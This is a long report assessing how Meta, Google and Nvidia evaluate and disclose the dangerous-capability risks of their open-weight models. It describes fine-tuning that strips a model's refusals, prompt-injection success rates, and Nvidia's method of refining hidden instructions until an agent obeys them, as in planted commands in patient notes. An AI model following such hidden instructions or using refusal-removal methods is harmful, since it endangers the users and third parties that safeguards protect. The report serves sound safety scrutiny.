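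Meta publishes some of its cybersecurity thresholds. It starts with simple hacking exercises. If the model solves at least 75% of any category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it high and moves to more realistic tests. Results that would confirm the high rating include a complete attack on a simulated corporate network that sets off no alarms, or a working attack on a critical vulnerability in widely used software. For an open-weight release, Meta also measures the model's hacking ability after fine-tuning. Outsiders could compare a published score with these thresholds, but not with OpenAI's biology thresholds, which are private.

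The biology rules are less specific about capability. Meta compares the model with experts where it can, but its main numerical example concerns refusals. A model rated high should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, and at least 40% under each attack in a typical set. Meta may raise these figures if its deployment plans increase the risk.

Meta's framework could allow the closed release of a model that Meta rates high in biology but that refuses 98% of dangerous questions. If Meta published the weights, though, the attacker that the framework describes could retrain the model to stop refusing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The open version could pass only if its refusals survived retraining or if the model fell below the high threshold without any safeguards. Meta's rule is therefore close to a ban on releasing the weights of high-rated models unless someone develops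 refusals that survive retraining.

Under version 2, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk decides whether to release a model. As chief AI officer, Wang therefore had authority over Meta's AI development and its release decisions. In August 2026 Zuckerberg announced that Meta's board would decide whether new models met safety criteria the board had approved, according to Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ*. He wrote that no one, including himself, should be solely responsible for such decisions. This would be an improvement if the board has its own expertise and is willing to refuse a release the company wants.

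In the framework, Meta also promises to publish a safety report "in a timely manner" in connection with each open or closed release of what it calls "Frontier AI". It promises to update the existing report promptly if it opens a previously closed model. Neither promise requires Meta to publish before it releases the weights. A delay of twenty days is tolerable for a closed model, because Meta can still add safeguards or withdraw the model if readers find a mistake. After an open-weight release, Meta can do neither for copies that people have already downloaded.

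### Muse Glimmer and the limits of "Frontier AI"

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion parameters, on 10 August 2026. Meta made it by distillation, which here meant training it to imitate the larger Muse Spark. It is meant mainly to run agents on people's own computers. A compressed version fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and loses about 1% of its accuracy on common benchmarks.

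Meta says in its model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse-Glimmer-30B*, that Glimmer is not "Frontier AI" under the company's framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. The framework's promises about capability training and safety reports therefore do not apply to it. Meta assessed the model anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it moderate or lower in all three areas.

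Only the chemical and biological rating comes from tests of Glimmer itself. The card includes two other models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6, and the much stronger Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Test | Muse Glimmer 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT (molecular biology) | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| HPCT (human pathogens) | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
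| VCT (virology) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology knowledge) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| WMDP-Chem (hazardous chemistry knowledge) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in lab procedures) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Meta argues from these scores that Glimmer is roughly in line with models of its size and weaker than larger open-weight models, so its release is unlikely to enable new threats. The scores support the comparison. Glimmer averages 62.1% over the six tests, between Qwen3.6 at 59.5% and Gemma 4 at 65.1%, and scores below Kimi K3 on every test. Meta also reports that its bottleneck tests gave Glimmer the same rating, but the card does not include those scores.

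Meta's marginal-risk argument is better than most because Meta names the baseline and publishes results for it. The argument is weakest on ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Glimmer comes within two points of Kimi K3 on it, and Glimmer runs on one consumer graphics card. Its lead over Gemma 4 on the same test is small enough to be chance, if Meta used the standard set of about 100 questions. Still, an attacker who wants a private laboratory assistant may care more about what runs on a desktop computer than about what the largest models can do.

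The card gives no human baseline, so readers can't tell how Glimmer compares with a trained biologist. Its 80.2% on ProtocolQA probably isn't comparable with the 42% that OpenAI reports for the median scientist, because OpenAI made its test-takers explain the fix in their own words. The original benchmark is multiple choice, which is easier, and Meta's much higher scores suggest that it used that format.

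The card contains no dangerous-capability results for cybersecurity or loss of control. Meta inferred both ratings because Glimmer is broadly weaker than the first version of Muse Spark, which it had rated moderate or lower in both areas. The inference is reasonable for raw ability, and Glimmer scored below Muse Spark on all six biology and chemistry tests. But Meta gave Muse Spark its cyber rating as a closed product inside Meta AI. The framework assesses cyber risk separately for each kind of release and includes fine-tuning for open weights. A model weaker than Muse Spark could still become better at hacking if someone trained it for that purpose. Glimmer is also built for long tasks with tools, the kind of work on which gpt-oss failed most often in OpenAI's hacking tests. Meta could have tested Glimmer's hacking ability directly with a modest set of exercises, run before and after fine-tuning.

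The card describes safety training against harmful requests but mentions neither adversarial fine-tuning nor filtering of hazardous material from the training data, which came from public sources, third parties and Meta's own products. Meta may have done either without disclosing it. For its tests of common uses such as chatbots, Meta evaluated Glimmer with filters on its inputs and outputs, and it recommends that businesses add such filters. The results therefore provide little evidence of how a copy would behave without them.

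Prompt injection and privacy are more immediate concerns for businesses that use Glimmer as an agent. In testing, prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in material the model reads, succeeded against Glimmer 28.4% of the time, compared with 25.6% for Gemma 4 and 40.3% for Qwen3.6. In a privacy test, Glimmer revealed personal information where it shouldn't have in 26.4% of cases, more than twice Gemma 4's rate and half Qwen3.6's.

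The exemption for models that are not "Frontier AI" is a larger problem than anything in Glimmer's scores. In the card, Meta justifies the exemption by comparing Glimmer with its own leading model, not with a fixed level of danger. If Meta's best model becomes twice as capable, a model that would have needed the full assessment a year earlier could be exempt without being any safer. Meta did not use this exemption for its next open release, although by then it had more advanced closed models.

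### Muse Spark Open

On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2 of Muse Spark, which Meta had first released as a closed product. Meta had launched version 1.3 by 2 September and then introduced a more advanced closed system, Muse Wonder.

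Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) covers safety in a few sentences. Because open weights carry their own risks, Meta gave the model additional safety post-training (training after the main phase to shape its behaviour). Meta reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It also evaluated the model under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and found that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Detailed results are in the model card on Hugging Face, according to the announcement, and Meta promises a full evaluation report "soon".

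Meta had not yet published the full report when it released the weights, just as it had not when it launched the closed Muse Spark in April. This time, Meta could not withdraw the model if readers of the report found a mistake.

The additional safety post-training probably makes the unmodified model safer for ordinary users, which is worthwhile. But its overall value is hard to judge because Meta's announcement does not estimate how much fine-tuning would undo it. Meta released the model with support for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and for reinforcement learning, the method that OpenAI used to remove gpt-oss's refusals. This support is normal for an open-weight model, and most people will use it to adapt the model to their work, but it also means that an attacker would not have to build the training software.

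The announcement does not mention adversarial fine-tuning, though Meta may well have done it, since version 2 of the framework required capability training before an open-weight release. The most important omission is the model's risk rating before safeguards. The first Muse Spark was rated high risk in chemistry and biology, and Meta could not rule out high risk in two areas for Muse Spark 1.1. A later version in the same family would probably be at least as capable. Muse Spark Open could therefore qualify for release under version 2 of the framework only if something other than Meta's monitoring had reduced its risk to moderate.

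This could have happened in several ways. Meta had assigned the earlier ratings partly because it could not rule out the risk, and more thorough tests may have shown that they were too cautious. Meta may have concluded that the new safety training would withstand retraining, though that would be a remarkable technical result, and it would be strange to omit it from a launch announcement. It may have decided that the model added little to what attackers could already download. Or the thresholds may have changed when Meta renamed the framework.

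The announcement uses the new name without explaining how the release thresholds compare with those in version 2. The new framework isn't necessarily weaker and could be stricter, but "met the thresholds" is only informative if readers know what the thresholds are. The announcement also doesn't mention a decision by Meta's board, although Zuckerberg had promised the board that role two months earlier.

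### Whether Kimi K3 explains the change

The easiest of these explanations to examine is that attackers already had an equally capable model. Meta's April report on Muse Spark and its August card for Glimmer share six biology and chemistry tests, so readers can compare the first Muse Spark with Kimi K3 on those tests.

| Test | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Kimi K3, in the Glimmer card | Muse Spark's lead |
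|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 54.4 | 58.9 | −4.5 |
| HPCT | 55.7 | 59.6 | −3.9 |
| VCT | 49.7 | 48.0 | +1.7 |
| WMDP-Bio | 88.4 | 89.1 | −0.7 |
| WMDP-Chem | 85.6 | 84.2 | +1.4 |
| ProtocolQA | 87.3 | 81.9 | +5.4 |

Each model leads on three tests, and their averages are 70.2 for Muse Spark and 70.3 for Kimi K3. By August, anyone could download a Chinese model that did about as well on these tests as the model Meta had rated high risk and kept closed in April. By then, keeping the first Muse Spark closed would have withheld little of the knowledge these tests measure.

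A difference of two or three points between Muse Spark and Kimi K3 could easily come from how Meta ran the tests. It ran Muse Spark in its "Thinking" configuration in April and may have used different prompts, tools or reasoning settings for Kimi K3 in August. The comparison also covers knowledge and troubleshooting but leaves out the bottleneck tests, which come closer to the practical work of an attack. Meta has not published scores on those tests under Kimi K3's name. Most importantly, the comparison uses the first Muse Spark, but Meta opened version 1.2. If version 1.2 is considerably better at biology, the comparison does less to justify releasing it.

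Version 2 of the framework is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. It covers only catastrophes that nobody could bring about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". The baseline is therefore a world without general-purpose AI, and on that wording a dangerous model does not become acceptable because a competitor has released an equally dangerous one. Meta's April rating fits this reading, since it rated Muse Spark high even though an open model had matched or beaten it on two of the three bottleneck tests. If Kimi K3 was the deciding factor in October, Meta either changed the rule or applied it differently.

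Some evidence suggests that Meta had started to think in terms of marginal risk. In the Glimmer card, Meta compared the model with existing open-weight models, including Kimi K3, and concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats. But the framework did not cover Glimmer, so Meta could make that argument without contradicting its own rules.

Meta's public reasons for opening its models have more to do with competition and access. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) notes that the company does not want Chinese labs to lead in open-source AI. In August, Zuckerberg called for the United States to remove hurdles for American open models so that they could become the best in the world, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). Meta can't have got the idea of returning to open weights from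 Kimi K3, because Zuckerberg had promised open models in the Muse family in April, when the Kimi model in Meta's safety report was still K2.5.

It could still have affected when Meta returned and with which model. Meta seems to open a model once it has something better to sell. On 2 September, it would not say whether it planned to open Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Six weeks later, it opened version 1.2. Wang cited security and performance as the reasons for keeping the most advanced models closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

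Most plausibly, Meta wanted to return to open weights for commercial and political reasons, and strong Chinese models made the safety risk of doing so look smaller. The promised evaluation report could test the claim about Chinese models only if it gives version 1.2's rating before safeguards and its scores after capability training, along with Kimi K3's scores under the same conditions.

### Wide distribution as a safeguard

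Zuckerberg thinks that restricting powerful AI is more dangerous than releasing its weights. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". If AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions may control it, he argues, they will hold extreme power, and history gives little reason to expect them to use it well. He would rather give everyone powerful AI, so that no company or government can dominate the rest.

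He also makes the practical argument that when more people and organisations have advanced AI, more of them can find weaknesses and protect their systems, according to InfoCom's *Ο Zuckerberg προειδοποιεί κατά της συγκέντρωσης ισχύος στην εποχή της AI* (2026). For biological and chemical threats, he wants policy to focus on controlling the production and distribution of dangerous materials and on developing treatments faster. He also proposes that AI companies provide governments with technical staff and early versions of models still in training, to help find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

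The argument is strongest for software. A hospital's security team can find a flaw with the same model an attacker would use, and once the software's maintainer has fixed it, everyone who installs the update is protected. Early access for governments would give defenders a head start, as would Meta's practice of opening a model some time after its closed release, if defenders use the interval.

The argument is much weaker for biology. Wide access to good AI models doesn't let people patch the human immune system as they would patch software. Vaccines and treatments need trials and factories, so their developers may take months or years to respond to an attack that one small group can carry out. Zuckerberg's own proposals reflect this, since he suggests controls on materials and faster drug approval, which are both measures outside the model. These may be good policies, but governments would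 have to enact them, and Meta published Muse Spark Open without waiting for that.

The essay also conflates access to a model with possession of its weights. There are options besides open weights and control by a tiny elite. Meta can let billions of people use a powerful model through Meta AI while keeping the weights and monitoring for misuse. For cybersecurity, the framework also includes the option of giving defenders, such as major software providers, access that the general public doesn't have. Neither option requires Meta to give attackers a model they can retrain.

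Open weights protect users from the company that made the model. A company that runs a closed service can change it, raise the price or cut off a user, and a government may be able to force it to. Someone who has the weights is protected from all of this, which is valuable if concentrated power is the main danger. But few individuals will be able to run Muse Spark Open themselves, because it needs about a terabyte of memory, and the cheapest Apple set-up that Engadget priced costs roughly $38,000. Most people will rent access from a hosting company, though they can choose among several.

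Meta's own release policy is the fact hardest to reconcile with Zuckerberg's argument that wide distribution makes powerful AI safer. If he is right, the most capable models most need to be distributed, but Meta keeps those closed, and Wang cites security as one of the reasons.

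## Google's Gemma models

Google builds its open-weight Gemma models from the same research as Gemini, its closed family, and makes them small enough to run on phones, laptops and single graphics cards. Gemma became much more capable between 2024 and 2026, but with each generation Google disclosed less about whether the models could help someone cause severe harm. It published scores on hacking tests for Gemma 2 in 2024. For Gemma 3, in March 2025, it described the models' knowledge of weapons-related science as low but gave no figure. The model card and technical report for Gemma 4, from 2026, include no results for weapons or hacking.

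### What Google tested

*Gemma 2* (2024) lists tests of hacking, spotting vulnerable code, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread without human help). The largest Gemma 2 model solved 34 of 76 exercises in InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles. It also solved 1 of 13 challenges in Google's own set and none of 13 challenges based on Hack the Box, a training site for hackers. These scores are modest, but readers can compare them with those of other models.

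Google's later documents contain no comparable figures. The table covers the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google's *Gemma 3n model card* (June 2025), the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* card on Hugging Face. Gemma 3n is a version for phones and other small devices.

| | Gemma 3 | Gemma 3n | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content policies, including child safety | Tested; violations "low", no figure | Tested; violations "minimal", no figure | Tested; violations "minimal", no figure |
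| CBRN knowledge | Tested; "low", no figure | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Hacking | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Removed from training data | Child sexual abuse material, some personal and sensitive data, unsafe content | The same | The same |

To test Gemma 3's content safety, Google wrote many synthetic hostile requests and had human raters mark which answers broke its policies. Google did not publish the resulting percentage. Google's *gemma 3 270m*, a later version of the Gemma 3 card, adds that a team separate from the developers runs some of the tests and keeps the prompts secret from them, so that they can't train the model to pass. The results go to an internal Responsibility & Safety Council before release. This arrangement is sensible, but Google used only English prompts for a family of models that it advertises as supporting more than 140 languages.

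Google also ran the content tests without separate safety filters, which is the right choice for an open-weight model. Meta used such filters when it tested common uses of Muse Glimmer. But Google's models still had their refusal training, so the tests only measured refusals.

Google tested Gemma 3's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks with multiple-choice questions. It used its own questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a set on chemical hazards from outside researchers that it cites only as a personal communication. Google describes the model's knowledge as "low" but does not give readers the questions or the score. "Low" could mean that the model did little better than guessing or, much less reassuringly, only that it did worse than an expert.

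Google explains that it ran this test because Gemma 3 had improved at science and mathematics. That reason applies even more strongly to Gemma 4. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the largest model's score rose from 42.4% for Gemma 3 to 84.3% for Gemma 4, partly because Gemma 4 can reason step by step before it answers. Its rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, rose from 110 to 2150. Google may have repeated the CBRN test and its hacking tests from 2024 without reporting the results. The earlier results can't substitute for new ones, because Gemma 4 is not a modified version of an older model, according to Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), published for the EU.

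### Testing in proportion to capability

According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Google gave Gemma 3 a "streamlined" set of tests because it follows the heuristic that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often provides enough assurance about less capable ones. It reserved detailed dangerous-capability evaluations for models that might pose a heightened risk.

In principle, Google can reasonably rely on tests of a large Gemini model when assessing a small Gemma model. If the Gemini model can't help a novice grow a pathogen, a Gemma model that does worse on every biology test almost certainly can't either, and repeating the tests would teach Google little. For example, the two versions of Gemma 3n scored 24.8% and 23.7% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science on which guessing among four answers gives 25%, so few people would learn to make a weapon from either version.

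But whether the larger model's safety result applies to Gemma depends on why that model passed. If Gemini lacks a dangerous ability, a weaker Gemma probably lacks it too. If Gemini has the ability and Google considers it safe because Google's servers block dangerous requests, the result doesn't apply to Gemma, which people run on their own machines. Google must also have tested the larger model after adversarial fine-tuning for the result to apply. Google doesn't name the model whose evaluation gave it assurance about Gemma 3, so outsiders can't check why that model passed or whether it was tested this way.

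The amount of testing should depend on whether a release can be reversed, as well as on the model's capability. Google acknowledges in the same report that the "irreversible nature of weight releases requires rigorous risk assessment". An open-weight model may therefore deserve more testing than a somewhat stronger closed one.

The principle also works badly for specialised models. A model can be weaker than Gemini overall but stronger in the one field it was trained for, so a general ranking is poor evidence of what it can do in that field. Google DeepMind released one specialised model, CellGemma, in December 2026 (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*). It built CellGemma on Gemma 4 to predict how cells respond to drugs, which is a long way from designing a weapon.

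Google also argued that larger and more powerful open models already existed and that releasing Gemma 3 would have a "negligible effect" on overall risk. It made this marginal-risk argument without naming a baseline or comparing dangerous capabilities. The argument was plausible in March 2025, when DeepSeek R1 ranked above Gemma 3 in Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers. But Google also advertises in the report that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 beat much larger open models there, including DeepSeek-V3 and a Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters. The existence of larger models is therefore weak evidence that Gemma 3 added negligible risk, especially as the compressed version needs only about 14 GB of memory for its weights. Google doesn't repeat the claim in the safety section of the Gemma 4 report.

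### Whether the Frontier Safety Framework applied

Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google evaluates models before release against "Critical Capability Levels", which are thresholds in areas such as biosecurity and autonomy, according to a summary in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026). In the technical reports for Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, Google writes that it balances development speed with targeted safety testing while "upholding the commitments" in the framework.

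Google claims to have followed the framework for both models, but neither safety section names a Critical Capability Level, describes a test against one or reports whether the model came close to one. For Gemma 3, Google most likely used the framework to decide how much testing the model needed, and chose the shorter set of tests plus the CBRN questions.

Google's disclosures about Gemma 4 are harder to interpret. Google states in both the card and the report that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations" as Gemini. If this includes the tests against Critical Capability Levels, Google has the results and hasn't published them. If it covers only the content policies that Google goes on to list, the sentence is misleading. The report's line about "targeted" testing fits the second reading better, but Google could settle the question by listing the evaluations.

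### A closed Gemini model from the same months

Google published its report on the closed Gemini 2.5 models in July 2025, a month after the Gemma 3n card. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes internal tests of dangerous capabilities and a separate exercise by an outside group. Experts in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics played malicious actors with a defined mission, limited resources and a deadline. They questioned the model to get the most useful information they could and wrote a plan, which was graded for scientific and logistical feasibility. Google then followed up on areas that needed further investigation.

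This exercise is much closer to a real threat than the multiple-choice test Google gave Gemma 3, because someone can know which toxin is most lethal and still fail to obtain the ingredients or keep to a schedule. Google also tested whether instructions hidden in material Gemini reads could hijack it, including when it calls outside software. The Gemma 3n card covers child safety, other content policies, and bias and stereotyping.

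The difference was reasonable for Gemma 3n, which could barely answer science questions. It is harder to defend for Gemma 4, which Google promotes for agents that call outside software. The safety sections of the Gemma 4 documents include no results for hijacking by hidden instructions, and readers can find a figure only in Meta's Muse Glimmer card.

Google's descriptions of training data differ less between its open and closed models. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists safety and quality filtering and the removal of pornographic, violent and illegal material, in terms about as general as those Google uses for Gemma. Google was more open about Gemini 2.5 than about Gemma when reporting results on dangerous capabilities, although those results are more useful for a model like Gemma, which it can't withdraw.

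### Gemma 4 on Meta's biology tests

Gemma 4 31B averaged about three points higher than Muse Glimmer and five points lower than the first Muse Spark on the six biology and chemistry tests in Meta's Glimmer card, which Unsloth reproduces. It trailed Muse Spark by less than two points on questions about human pathogens and by 11.5 on troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

Gemma 4 therefore scores between a model Meta considered safe to release with open weights and one it considered dangerous without safeguards. These scores can't show which side of Meta's threshold Gemma 4 belongs on, especially as Meta hasn't published results for Gemma 4 on its bottleneck tests. The caution about comparing Meta's April and August scores applies here too.

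Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, according to *Gemma 4* (2026), a review by the Irish research group AIAL. Six days later, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed product. Meta published a long safety report on its model, while Google disclosed no biology results for Gemma 4, which scored somewhat lower than Muse Spark but was released with its weights.

Under Google's own principle, Gemma 4 is close enough to another company's high-risk category to be a good candidate for the detailed assessment that Google reserves for heightened risk, though none of this shows that the model is dangerous. The argument that Gemma is less capable than Gemini was stronger in 2025, when Gemma 3 scored 42.4% on GPQA Diamond and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 64.7%. Gemma 4 has since scored almost 20 points higher than Gemini 2.0 Pro. Meta's exemption for models less capable than Muse Spark has the same weakness.

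### Data filtering and the version without refusal training

Google publishes most Gemma models in both a pre-trained version, trained only on the initial body of text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. The pre-trained version is less convenient as a chatbot, but researchers and businesses often prefer it as a starting point for training a model for their own purposes.

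An attacker who starts from the pre-trained version of Gemma 3 has no refusals to remove. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Google says it filtered the pre-training data to make both the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions less likely to produce harmful content, and further trained the instruction-tuned version to avoid such content. It ran its safety evaluations on the instruction-tuned models. Data filtering is thus the main safeguard Google describes for the pre-trained version, and Google says very little about the filtering.

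In the Gemma 3n and Gemma 4 model cards, Google describes "rigorous" removal of child sexual abuse material at several stages, automated removal of some personal and other sensitive data, and filtering for quality and safety in line with its policies. It doesn't mention removing hazardous biology or chemistry material, which OpenAI removed from gpt-oss's training data with its CBRN filters. Google's safety filtering could cover such material, but Google doesn't list the topics it filtered, say how much it removed, or compare the results with an unfiltered model.

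Google's best-documented work on training data concerns privacy. To test Gemma 3 for memorisation, Google gave the models the first 50 tokens of passages from the training data and checked whether they reproduced the next 50. The models memorised much less than earlier ones, and an automated scan found no personal information in the memorised text. Google could likewise report a method, a comparison and a result for a filter for hazardous science.

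### ShieldGemma and the work left to the deployer

Google offers companion filter models called ShieldGemma. The first set, from 2024, checks text going into and out of a model. ShieldGemma 2, which Google announced alongside Gemma 3 in *Safer and Multimodal*, checks images for sexually explicit content, violence and other dangerous content. According to the *ShieldGemma model card*, Google trained this 4-billion-parameter model from Gemma 3. Google recommends it for screening images that users send to a model or that an image generator produces.

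A business that wants to use ShieldGemma 2, Google's filter for harmful images, has to install it, choose a cut-off for how confident the filter must be before it blocks an image, and handle its mistakes. Google reports the filter's accuracy on an internal benchmark as an "optimal F1" score. F1 combines the share of flagged images that are truly harmful with the share of harmful images that the filter catches, and "optimal" means that Google used the cut-off that gave the best score. A children's app and a news archive would need different cut-offs, and neither should expect to match Google's accuracy exactly on its own images.

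The filter, ShieldGemma 2, also takes memory. Google made it from a Gemma 3 model that needs 2.6 GB even when compressed, while the phone version of the smallest Gemma 4 model needs 0.8 GB. In a phone app, the filter would therefore need about three times as much memory as the model it checks.

Google has also dropped most of its contractual control. To download Gemma 3 from Hugging Face, users had to accept Google's terms, which prohibited certain uses, but Google approved them immediately, without vetting. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that doesn't restrict what people use the software for. Google has therefore given up a legal basis for acting against a business that openly misuses the model, though criminals would have ignored the old terms anyway. Google still promises in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* to monitor downstream use, but it can't monitor what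 people do with the model on their own computers.

### Answers to the five questions

1. **Dangerous capabilities:** Google tested Gemma 3's CBRN knowledge but published neither a score nor a baseline. For Gemma 3n and Gemma 4, such tests are not disclosed.
2. **Adversarial fine-tuning:** Not disclosed for any of the three.
3. **Data filtering:** Google removed child sexual abuse material and some personal data. Whether it removed hazardous science is not disclosed, and it offers no evidence of what its safety filtering did to the models' knowledge.
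4. **Safeguards that survive modification:** Google claims none. It publishes guides to fine-tuning Gemma and tells developers to add safeguards suited to their own products.
5. **Outside checks and timing:** Google names no outside safety tester for Gemma in these documents. The Gemma 4 technical report came out in July 2026, about three months after the first weights, and its safety section adds little to the card beyond the reference to the Frontier Safety Framework.

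## Nvidia's Nemotron models

Nvidia publishes the weights, training recipes and much of the training data for its Nemotron models, so outsiders can learn more about how it made them than about how OpenAI, Meta or Google made theirs. Nvidia discloses much less about what an attacker could do with the models. It describes the safety training of Nemotron 3 Ultra, its largest model, in some detail, but the main results in the technical report include no refusal test or dangerous-capability evaluation.

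### What comes with the weights

The Nemotron 3 family has three main sizes. Nano has 31.6 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Super has 120 billion, with 12 billion active, and Ultra has 550 billion, with 55 billion active. When Nvidia released Ultra on 4 June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked it the most intelligent American open-weight model, but behind the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, as *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports. Nemotron 3.5 models for agents followed in October, and Nvidia plans to release Nemotron 4 Super in early 2027.

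In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the paper that introduced the family, Nvidia promised to release all the weights, more than 10 trillion tokens of data and the training recipes. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on the largest model, Nvidia released the base model, the finished model, a compressed version and the model that graded answers during chat training. Nvidia also released training environments, 173 billion tokens of new computer code, a large set of legal texts and a collection of post-training data.

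The model card has separate parts for safety, bias, privacy and explainability. This layout suits business customers, whose lawyers can find the privacy answers without reading about the architecture, but some answers lack detail. In the explainability part, Nvidia names the tool it used to check synthetic training data, a filter built on Google's small Gemma 3 model and fine-tuned on Nvidia's content-safety dataset. That answer gives no figures for how much data the filter removed or how often it was wrong.

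### How Nvidia trained Ultra to behave safely

Nvidia started with 45,000 English safety examples it had assembled for Super. It matched each prompt to a policy for how the model should respond, then generated reasoning and an answer that followed the policy. Nvidia wanted the model to consider the safety guidelines before answering.

For Ultra, Nvidia translated these examples into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese. It then translated each one back into English, compared it with the original and discarded the 10 to 15% in each language that matched poorly. It kept about 15,000 per language, bringing the total to about 135,000. Two-thirds of the safety examples are therefore translations, which add no new kinds of danger. Ultra's pre-training data also includes Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese, which this safety set does not cover. Nvidia used further safety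 exercises in reinforcement learning that may have helped in those languages, but the main results include no test of this.

Nvidia put more original work into resistance to prompt injection. For example, a hospital worker might ask an agent to summarise a patient's notes in which someone has planted an instruction to change a different record. Nvidia built many tasks like this, covering unauthorised actions, altered data, stolen data and denial of service. It had Super rewrite each hidden instruction until Nano followed it, and kept only the attacks that worked.

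Nvidia used these attacks to train a specialist copy of Ultra, one of more than ten "teachers". The main model then attempted tasks from every teacher's specialty, and Nvidia trained it to match the relevant teacher's choice of each token.

The scoring rule for prompt injection is simple and clear. The agent fails only if it uses the tool the attacker wanted with the details the attacker wanted, so an agent that obeyed the hidden instruction but got one detail wrong would pass. Nvidia also selected the attacks for their success against Nano, which is much smaller than Ultra, so Ultra may resist them more easily than attacks developed against Ultra itself.

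### What the Ultra results leave out

Nvidia groups Ultra's evaluations into agentic work, reasoning and knowledge, conversation and instruction following, long documents, and languages, with no category for safety. The main results don't include refusal rates, jailbreak scores (jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusals), or tests of weapons knowledge or hacking.

Nvidia also published no result for its prompt-injection training, though it describes the method. It reports how much Ultra learned from its teachers on eleven benchmarks. On a test of telecom customer service, for example, Ultra closed 90% of the gap between its earlier score and the teacher's. None of the eleven measures resistance to hidden instructions, so a business cannot tell how often the defence works.

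The closest thing to a safety result is a test of how often Ultra avoids inventing facts. Ultra scored 78.7, the best of the seven open models compared, though its factual accuracy was only 24.1, against 46.8 for the most accurate model. Ultra seems unusually likely to decline to answer instead of guessing. This is useful in an office assistant, but the test doesn't measure Ultra's knowledge of pathogens.

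To test whether Ultra's skills would carry over to unfamiliar work, Nvidia set aside two agent benchmarks during development and ran them only once, on the final model, so that it could not tune Ultra to pass them. A safety test run the same way would have been valuable evidence.

The report's sections on post-training and evaluation don't describe any adversarial fine-tuning. Nvidia may have done some privately, and it was well equipped to, since it had already trained more than ten specialist models from versions of Ultra. Training another to specialize in virology or hacking, then running the usual capability tests, would have been much like what OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

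The exercise matters more for Nemotron than for most open-weight models because Nvidia releases much of what an attacker would otherwise have to build, including a base model without Nvidia's safety post-training, working recipes and training environments. The compressed version of Ultra takes up roughly 350 GB, which fits in the memory of a server with eight 80 GB chips, and the well-funded attacker that OpenAI imagined could afford such a server.

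Stronger Chinese models were already available when Ultra came out. But Nvidia's published comparisons with Chinese models cover office work, coding and mathematics, so they can't support an argument that releasing Ultra added little risk beyond that of existing models.

### Nvidia's risk framework

Nvidia does have published rules for such risks. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025) describes how the company sorts its products into five risk classes, MR1 to MR5. Nvidia rates each model on what it can do, where people will use it and how independently it acts, and the highest of the three ratings determines the class.

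| Class | Examples of what leads to it | What Nvidia requires |
|---|---|---|
| MR1 and MR2 | Translation, text generation, use in shops or schools | Engineers record the test results |
| MR3 | Molecule discovery, use in healthcare or politics | Engineers record safeguards and results, with periodic review |
| MR4 | Many distinct abilities, use in defence, an autonomous agent that humans oversee | Detailed assessment, approved by the head of the business unit |
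| MR5 | Many undefined abilities, an autonomous agent that acts without the user's approval | Detailed assessment, approved by an independent committee such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee |

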